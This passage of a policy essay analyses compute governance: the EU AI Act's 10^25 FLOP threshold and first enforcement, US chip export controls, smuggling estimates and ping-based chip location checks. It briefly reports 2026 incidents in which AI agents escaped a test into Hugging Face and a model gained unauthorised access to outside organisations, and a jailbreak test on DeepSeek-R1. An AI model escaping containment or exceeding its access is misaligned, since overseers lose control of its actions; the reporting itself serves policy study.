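The split also doesn't follow the line between misuse and misalignment as neatly as my example implies. The real disagreement is between people who fear a known ability and people who fear an unknown one. If Bea thinks that any model able to copy itself onto other computers is dangerous, she fears a fixed ability and needs a falling threshold, just as Alice does. She would also refuse to let the threshold rise if researchers had learned nothing from a year of experience about whether the older models were safe. Alice might care most about a new kind of cyberattack that only the newest model can carry out. People who worry about misuse more often fear a known ability, because they can usually say which weapon concerns them.

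### Whether the Commission will change the number

The Act provides for updating the number as it ages. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the whole law.

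Those two examples don't settle whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable than it used to be, which is a reason to lower the threshold. They also leave such a model further behind the state of the art, which is a reason to raise it. The Act defines the upper tier by comparison with the most advanced models, so a rising threshold fits its text better.

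In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had been urging the Commission to update the number, but that it hadn't committed to doing so. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months. In July the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), mainly to deal with missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The consolidated text from the end of that month still sets the threshold at 10^25.

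A higher threshold would reduce the workload of the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The office had a 36-person evaluation unit when its powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above the threshold, or about two for each person in the unit. They say the Commission could either hire more people and reduce the requirements for less risky models, or remove some models from the upper tier.

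Raising the threshold and using the power to designate smaller models would probably serve both women better than leaving things alone. For Bea, the threshold would follow the frontier almost automatically, and for Alice, the Commission could designate cheaper models with known dangerous abilities. But designation depends on a small office noticing the model, which may happen too late if its parameters can be downloaded.

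### The first enforcement

The AI Office's powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, demand access to a model to test it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines go up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and will use these powers where discussions aren't enough.

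The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55, so the compute threshold already affects which questions companies have to answer.

The most important case so far concerns the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient.

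An independent scientific panel that advises the AI Office helped write the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. The Commission calls these cases "loss-of-control incidents". Unlike California's reporting duty, its questions don't depend on whether anyone was hurt or whether the agents meant to deceive.

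*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories ask the EU to check what companies report about their compute and test results. They also want to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. At present, the strictest duties depend largely on what providers declare about themselves. Since companies rarely publish parameter and token counts any more, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a model reported as just under the threshold really was.

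Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the escapes. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers told reporters that this exemption applies to the tests. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that come from a model's development, and that providers may have to notify it before training ends, which would be odd if the Act didn't apply to unreleased models. It could also cite a recital that says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, even though the recital exempts some purely internal uses of ordinary models. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties themselves.

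Either answer is acceptable to Alice, since most of the misuse she fears starts after release. The answer matters a great deal to Bea. If the exemption applies, the Commission will hear about a dangerous model before training starts and can act once the model is on sale, but it will have little power over the model in the months between, which is when OpenAI's agents got out.

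## Export controls on AI chips

The European and Californian laws count the operations in a training run, whereas US export controls on AI chips, aimed mainly at China, limit how powerful a chip a company may sell and who may buy it. They don't restrict which models a buyer that already has enough chips can train. The controls began in October 2022, a year before the first training threshold.

Supporters argue mainly that the controls keep powerful AI from hostile armies and criminals, keep the United States ahead of China, and gain time to make AI safe. Bea, who fears misalignment, cares most about gaining time. But the time is useful to her only if American developers spend it on safety work, which export controls don't require.

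### How the rules measure a chip

The rules score a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is:

1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP

A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence to be exported to China, as do some slower chips that have high performance for their area.

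The first version of the rules covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but has slower connections to other chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcast ChinaTalk in February 2025 that developers could train models in ways that got around the slower connections. The government extended the rules to cover chips like the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

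| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Difference from the H100 | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16,000 | None | Restricted since its release in 2022 |
| H800 | 16,000 | Slower connections | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Much slower calculation, faster memory | Allowed until April 2025, then again from August 2025 for a share of the revenue |
| H200 | 16,000 | More and faster memory | President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales if the government got a 25 per cent cut |

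A limit on each chip's performance is a poor substitute for a limit on training compute. About 100,000 H20s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could pass 10^26 FLOP in six or seven months, though inefficiently. The H20 is better suited to inference, and Amodei wanted to ban it because newer models depend more on inference.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other things that the controls depend on but do not provide. Officials would need ways to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a buyer passes it on to another country, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent chips or combining many weaker ones.

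### Subsidiaries and rented chips

Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply a company outside China if its ultimate parent is Chinese. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system with several tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Unusually for export controls, the rule also used a training compute threshold, restricting exports of the unpublished parameters of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

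The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. The rule had moved some older requirements to a new place in the regulations, so sellers began to ask whether those had lapsed too. A year later, an anonymous memo in Washington alleged that Chinese companies could now buy the most advanced chips without restriction. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, responded with a notice that the licence requirement for subsidiaries had applied all along, though some officials privately disagreed.

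Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. Export law allowed this because it covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

The bureau tried to close this route in November 2026 with an interim rule that took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is:

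12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore comes closer to limiting training runs than the older controls do. It counts connected data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one customer's job across several linked buildings. But a Chinese company could still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres, which would work for answering users' questions.

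Data centres that already supply more than this have 90 days to get a licence. Sellers now also need a licence to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company is American. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick chose these countries because buyers there might pass chips on. The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its restriction on model parameters.

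### The reasons and who gives them

The government's main reason for the restrictions is national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the official announcement of the November rule, also calls the United States the global leader in AI and promotes the worldwide use of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. It does not mention criminals or loss of control. According to the rule, the restrictions will make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models with American chips.

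Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a different reason in the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. He says Chinese developers use distillation to copy abilities from American models, and the US probably can't stop this completely. He argues that it should instead deny them the chips they need for the rest of the training. This reason has more to do with intellectual property and the profits of American developers than with what the models might do.

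Jack Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, told a House committee that without strong controls, frontier-scale data centres could move overseas, as solar panel and battery production had. Tarun Chhabra (2025), also of Anthropic, told a Senate committee that chips and chipmaking tools were the most significant factor within American control that could let China catch up.

Amodei has given all three main reasons for export controls. In January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, an official in Trump's first administration, published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* in The Wall Street Journal, which called for strong controls to keep the US ahead. Later that month, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the goal was to stop authoritarian governments from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should still share in the medical and scientific benefits of AI. A few days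 later, he told ChinaTalk that a lead over China would give American developers time to be careful.

In its paper, Anthropic adds repression and crime to the list. It argues that powerful AI could let a government watch and punish its citizens without many loyal people to do the work. It also points to weak safeguards in Chinese models. In a US government test, one version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

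Alice, who fears misuse, would find most of this persuasive. But as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out, chip controls can't prevent a Chinese developer from publishing a model it has already trained. Since January 2026 the best downloadable models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI, so a criminal willing to wait would not be delayed long. Running the largest of these models still takes specialised chips. McGuire notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3, the best Chinese model in mid-2026, is too large for an ordinary desktop computer.

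Anthropic also has a commercial interest in export controls, because they hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia has the opposite interest. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* contrasts Anthropic's support for stronger controls with the positions of Nvidia and Microsoft.

### How much compute Chinese developers have

Chinese chipmakers supply far less computing power than American chip designers do. Anthropic cites an analysis of product plans which found that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, would produce 4 per cent as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The comparison leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips, which would widen the gap, and other Chinese manufacturers, which would narrow it. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's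 AI sector, but only if the US government tightened its restrictions.

Epoch AI's estimates for individual models also suggest a shortage. Several of the best Chinese models of 2025, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, each took between 3 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which would put them below the European Union's threshold. Alibaba's larger Qwen3-Max may have taken 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the estimate for xAI's Grok 4.

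Models trained with less compute weren't always much weaker. On Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests into one score, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 136.5. Grok 3, released at about the same time, scored 138.7 with roughly 100 times the training compute. For comparison, the average gap between open and closed models in 2026 was four months, or 8 points.

Chinese executives complain about the shortage too. Anthropic quotes one who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". But export controls don't explain all of the difference in compute. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), so American companies would probably have had far more chips even without the controls.

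### What DeepSeek's results show

DeepSeek released V3, the base model for R1, in December 2024. When R1 followed a month later, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent. Many commentators concluded that if a Chinese company could rival OpenAI's o1 for $6 million, the controls had failed.

The $6 million is a plausible cost for one training run. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and an H800 at 40 per cent of peak performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The run would therefore take about 2.3 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.7 million at $2.50 an hour. That figure excludes the cost of buying the chips, the staff, and earlier experiments and failed attempts.

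DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s worth around $1 billion. If some 10,000 were H100s, as Amodei said on ChinaTalk, DeepSeek could have trained V3 on those alone in about ten days. A shortage of chips can't have been much of an obstacle to this model. The H800s were probably legal when DeepSeek bought them, but any H100s must have reached it through smuggling or a front company abroad. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied fully with the controls.

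Amodei argues that V3's price was also roughly what one should have expected. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. V3 was trained about a year after the best American models and was, in his view, about a factor of two worse on the scaling curve, so it should have cost about an eighth as much. Anthropic spent a few tens of millions of dollars on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so $6 million is no cheaper than the trend predicts. Amodei was judging a competitor, and the factor of two is his own guess, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number.

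Others think that the controls helped DeepSeek by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings Institution article which argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress in this way. Amodei replies that DeepSeek had plenty of chips and simply has very talented engineers. If he's right about the chips, V3 is weak evidence for either side, because it shows neither that scarcity made DeepSeek inventive nor what a company under real scarcity could do.

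The controls were meant to work on a larger scale. Amodei doubts anyone designed them to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, since smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade much more easily than $100 billion. He wants to keep Chinese developers from getting millions of chips. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone now has about 30 times the capacity of DeepSeek's reported fleet, even counting every chip in that fleet as an H100. A much better test of the controls than V3 is whether they can prevent a Chinese company from assembling a cluster of similar size.

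### The gap between American and Chinese models

By Epoch AI's index, the world's most capable model has been American at every point since 2023. Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

US government testers found a similar gap in 2026, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. They tested DeepSeek V4 in five areas, including cybersecurity and mathematics, and rated it about level with GPT-5, an American model released eight months earlier. DeepSeek had said V4 roughly matched much newer models. V4 came close to them in mathematics but did worse in the government's private tests than DeepSeek's report suggested. A joint American and British assessment later put Kimi K3 about six months behind in hacking.

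By contrast, The Next Web reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 per cent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Both findings can be right, because seven months of progress may add only a few points if the best models all score near the top of a test. A lead in months is more useful for judging export controls, because the controls are meant to gain time. News coverage has been just as divided. ABC News published *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026) in September, and in November *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a gap of up to nine months.

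None of these figures isolates the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would be if American companies had sold chips freely since 2022. Chinese developers also got around the controls, so the measured gap may be smaller than it would have been under perfect enforcement. The White House said in July 2026 that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand and on data taken from American models. Going to Thailand for chips suggests that the controls are a real inconvenience to Chinese developers, even though they can be evaded. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that analysts also see other explanations for the companies' progress.

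Nvidia argues that refusing to sell chips to China gives Huawei more customers and helps it catch up. Amodei accepts that Chinese chips will probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but he considers this almost irrelevant because he expects the critical period for AI to come by 2030 at the latest. This disagreement is about how soon very powerful AI will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2045 has good reason to worry that export controls will strengthen Huawei, whether or not they think AI will have goals.

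### Racing and lead time

People who worry about misalignment have long worried about races too, because a developer that fears being overtaken may skip safety tests. Cutting China off from chips could make a race more intense. It gives the Chinese government a reason to spend more on its own chips. It also gives the government a reason to suspect that any American proposal to slow down is meant to keep China behind, since the US would keep its lead if both countries froze their AI at today's level.

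In September 2026, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the US wanted "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while asking for restrictions to slow it down.

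Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't just stop while China continues, but worries that a large American lead would make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a report warning that Chinese leaders might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought the US was about to gain a lasting advantage. He also points out that Amodei warns in his essay that AI could escape human control, but assumes when writing about China that AI will obey whichever country owns it.

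That last criticism isn't entirely fair. In the passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and that if they kept control, they could use it to dominate democracies. He intends his argument for an American lead to apply in both cases, but it is weaker in the first, because an American company could lose control too.

Amodei responds to the worry about racing by arguing that two evenly matched countries would find it hardest to slow down. On ChinaTalk he said that opponents of American safety laws were "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the US slowed down without a lead. He suggested that a two-year lead might let American developers spend six months making their models safe and still stay in front. Export controls can lengthen the lead without requiring American companies to go faster. He admitted the plan might be futile.

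The present US lead of seven months is much too small to allow a useful slowdown. A quarter of it is about seven weeks, whereas Amodei wrote in his 2026 essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Anthropic thinks tighter controls and action against distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, but a one-year slowdown would still use up at least half of it.

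A single company also cannot use the US lead over China for safety work on its own. If Anthropic paused for six months, OpenAI could overtake it long before DeepSeek did. Amodei's plan therefore includes coordination among companies in democratic countries. Some of this coordination would need government support, and he has since proposed legislation for the US. Without such measures, a longer lead over China might only give American companies more time to race one another.

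The critics also lack good evidence for their alternative. Amodei said in 2025 that American officials had tried to discuss AI safety with China and, as he understood it, found little interest. Selling China more chips wouldn't necessarily have changed that. The US could even use the controls in negotiations, by offering to relax them in return for limits on training that both sides could check. But the US would then have to be willing to restore access to chips, and Amodei wants it to stop selling them to China altogether.

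### National rivalry and AI risk

Most of the political support for chip controls seems to come from rivalry with China. A politician can support them to protect the US military's advantage or American jobs, without having a view about AI catastrophes. The controls are therefore a good example of a compute policy that doesn't depend on AI having goals. They are also poor evidence that people who fear misuse and people who fear misalignment agree about AI, because politicians concerned about China might have adopted much the same policy without either group.

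The H200 decision suggests that even rivalry wasn't always decisive. Trump moved to allow sales of a chip with nearly seven times the score of the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). A fee makes sense if the main concern is how much money the US makes from the trade. It makes no difference in the cases of Alice, Bea or a general, because the chip works just as well after Nvidia has paid.

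The November rule is stricter, but it also focuses on who owns the chips. A Brazilian company now needs a licence for chips that the Brazilian subsidiary of an American company can buy without one. That exemption is sensible if the danger is that chips will end up in China. Alice might accept it, because she trusts American companies to know their customers. Bea thinks the subsidiary could lose control of a model just as easily as the Brazilian company.

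## Tracking chips after they are sold

Export controls do little good if smugglers can move the chips to China after the sale. They moved more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate cited in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Feldgoise and two colleagues have studied how officials could check where exported chips are, and Congress may soon require such checks. The checks might catch smugglers, but they wouldn't show whether a chip was being used to train a dangerous model.

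### How many chips reach China

The figure appears to come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median estimate of 466,000 chips and a 90 per cent range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Many of the chips were faster than an H100, so Epoch AI puts their combined power at about 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's total compute. A single cluster of that size, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under five days. But the chips are spread among many buyers, and one vendor said companies ordered only 200 or 300 from him at a time.

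Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts with indictments and news investigations about chips that left the legal supply chain. These cover about 157,000 chips, most of them from two cases. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, though the prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them.

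Epoch AI then reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and raises it to allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed. The second adjustment matters far more. If 100,000 smuggled chips have been detected, a detection rate of 80 per cent implies a total of 125,000, but a rate of 10 per cent implies a million. Epoch AI considers any rate in that range plausible, and its central guess is about 25 per cent, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

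The second method multiplies the number of vendors selling smuggled chips in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Reporters could find and interview these vendors because selling the chips isn't illegal in China. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents and the second about 700,000. That the estimates are close is only mildly reassuring, because both probably count some of the same chips and both depend on guesses about what reporters missed.

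Other evidence suggests that chips are being smuggled on a large scale but gives less support for any particular number. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces several likely routes, including purchases by universities, using Chinese government records and trade data. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the rules.

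A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. The Bureau of Industry and Security learns about smuggling mainly from trade records, intelligence, tips and occasional visits to buyers. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments. But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. Chips that could help confirm their own location would give investigators a better idea of where to look.

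### Timing a signal

The leading proposal is ping-based location verification. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip replies, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most 5 of them travelling in each direction, so the chip is at most this far away:

200 km per millisecond × 5 milliseconds = 1,000 km

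The chip is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and both the network equipment and the chip take time to handle the message.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the buyer has promised to keep the chips in Malaysia. Mainland China is well over 1,000 km from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip isn't there. A reply after 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km. That range includes Hong Kong and part of southern China, but the chip might still be in Malaysia on a slow connection. Officials could send an inspector or try again from a second server, since the chip must be within range of both servers.

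A quick reply can therefore clear a chip of suspicion, but a slow one only gives officials a reason to ask questions. So does a missing reply, because the machine may have broken or the network may have failed.

In 2024, the think tank IAPS proposed using delays to locate chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* accepts that delays are much less precise than GPS, but argues that they are harder to falsify and precise enough to enforce export controls. To tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, an official doesn't need its exact address. The method may also work on chips that companies already sell. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports a demonstration on H100s.

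### Pings against inspections

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five categories of method in CSET's 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the data centre
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, pings, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to

The CSET researchers judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. The researchers recommend that the bureau initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

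To choose between the two remaining methods, pings and physical inspections, they simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to find. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

This result on cost is strong and intuitive, since an inspector has to travel to each site while a server can contact thousands of chips remotely. It doesn't depend on a single set of assumptions, although the real world could lie outside the range the researchers tried. It also measures only how many chips are found, while officials care about how much smuggling is prevented. Feldgoise says that checks could deter some smugglers by raising their costs, but that nobody can know how many. He also says pings have serious limitations, and he would keep physical inspections to follow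 up on suspicious cases.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering mandatory checks since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a similar bill in the House. The Trump administration was sympathetic to the idea. In its AI Action Plan, the White House told the Commerce Department to explore location verification for advanced chips, as Cotton reminded the Commerce Secretary in a letter (Senator Cotton's office, 2025).

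The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Huizenga's bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Supermicro. The vote was 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, though Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) mentions a voice vote. The chairman, Brian Mast, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the US needed to be confident its chips wouldn't end up with the Chinese military.

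The committee's text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip exported. The department could accept regular audits at the buyer's site, a trusted company's statement that it still has all its chips, or pings, so the mechanism needn't be inside the chip. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden destinations, the company would have a reasonable time to fix the mechanism before it had to tell the bureau.

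In June, Huizenga offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Comparing its text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), with the earlier versions shows that the duties had become weaker since 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) describes the changes made up to March.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
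|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms required within | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, as far as the department's own study recommends |
| Reports of failed checks | Required within 180 days | Required within 1 year | Optional |
| Study of stronger mechanisms due after | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| If the study finds suitable ones | Department must require them | Department may require them | Department may require them |

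The June version also lets the department waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they unduly burden American competitiveness. It doesn't direct the department to require kill switches, limits on where a chip will work, or location checks that need hardware changes. None of its requirements apply to chips inside the United States.

In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's defence bill would probably include the Act, along with two other bills on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. Negotiations over the chip bills continued in November. Tiahrt, a former congressman,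 urged Congress not to harm the chip industry in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Rehman expected the final text in December.

If the June version became law at the end of 2026, the first mechanisms would be due at the end of 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, thinks very dangerous AI could arrive before some of these deadlines and wants the department to act well ahead of them. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, while nuclear inspectors make both surprise and scheduled visits.

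### What the industry says

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the House bill, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives in private, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

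Foster has an interest in the bill and says Nvidia never put this in writing, but Nvidia's behaviour fits his account fairly well. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. A year later, two days before Huang's Senate testimony, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would make some foreign cloud companies use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits.

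This makes it hard to argue that companies can't check locations at all, though the checks might not work against a determined smuggler. Fleet Intelligence sounds more like an inventory tool than a system that pings chips from a trusted server, and the CSET researchers thought inventory tools weren't secure enough. A voluntary scheme also lets Nvidia decide which customers to check. Huang says Nvidia didn't knowingly sell to companies that diverted chips to China (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). A legal duty to check would be most useful for sales that Nvidia didn't know were suspicious.

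#### Spying and lost sales

Some critics have compared the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read people's messages. The CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, replies that a ping doesn't reveal what a chip is computing. It also says companies would keep the location data, and would contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

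The first reply is sound, but the second is too reassuring about the June text, which lets the Commerce Department verify for itself where an exported chip is and who owns it, and keep a record of each chip's location and current user. The department could also demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, selling or guarding the chips. A foreign buyer might reasonably dislike this even if nobody could see its data.

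If enough buyers disliked tracking, they might choose chips from another country. The bill includes a waiver because of this concern. The CAIS Action Fund argues instead that reliable location checks would let the bureau approve more sales with less risk. At present, it says, the bureau has to choose between broad restrictions that push customers towards Chinese chips and looser rules that let smugglers obtain American ones. The bill asks the department whether it could relax export controls for chips that have location-checking mechanisms, and Cotton has suggested faster customs clearance for them in Malaysia.

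#### The view from China

An article from Fudan University in Shanghai discusses the bill as an example of American monitoring of how customers use chips throughout the chips' lives. This goes further than the bill, which is about where the chips are. But a Chinese company can't easily inspect all the software on an American chip, so that difference may not reassure it. The same suspicion could affect any later plan to put American monitoring equipment in Chinese data centres.

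### Where a chip is and what it computes

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location means little by itself. A processor in Singapore could be serving an American company or be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. The objection is right about rented chips. When a Chinese developer rents computers in Thailand, every chip may be where the seller said it would be. At Huang's hearing, members of the Senate committee complained about both smuggling and remote access, but location checks can help only with smuggling.

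Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between verifying a chip's location, its user and its use. Enforcing a ban on exports to China mostly requires verifying location and user, while enforcing a limit on training compute requires verifying use, including for chips that have never left the United States.

Location checks help Alice, who fears misuse, if the people she fears are in China and can't get enough chips legally. They do much less for Bea, who fears misalignment. If a company in Texas trains a model that might escape the company's control, proof that its 100,000 chips are in Texas doesn't help her. The bill might even leave her worse off if better checks led the US to approve more exports, because more companies could then train large models. The CAIS Action Fund shares many of her worries about AI, but these arguments for the bill concern privacy,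 exports and American dominance.

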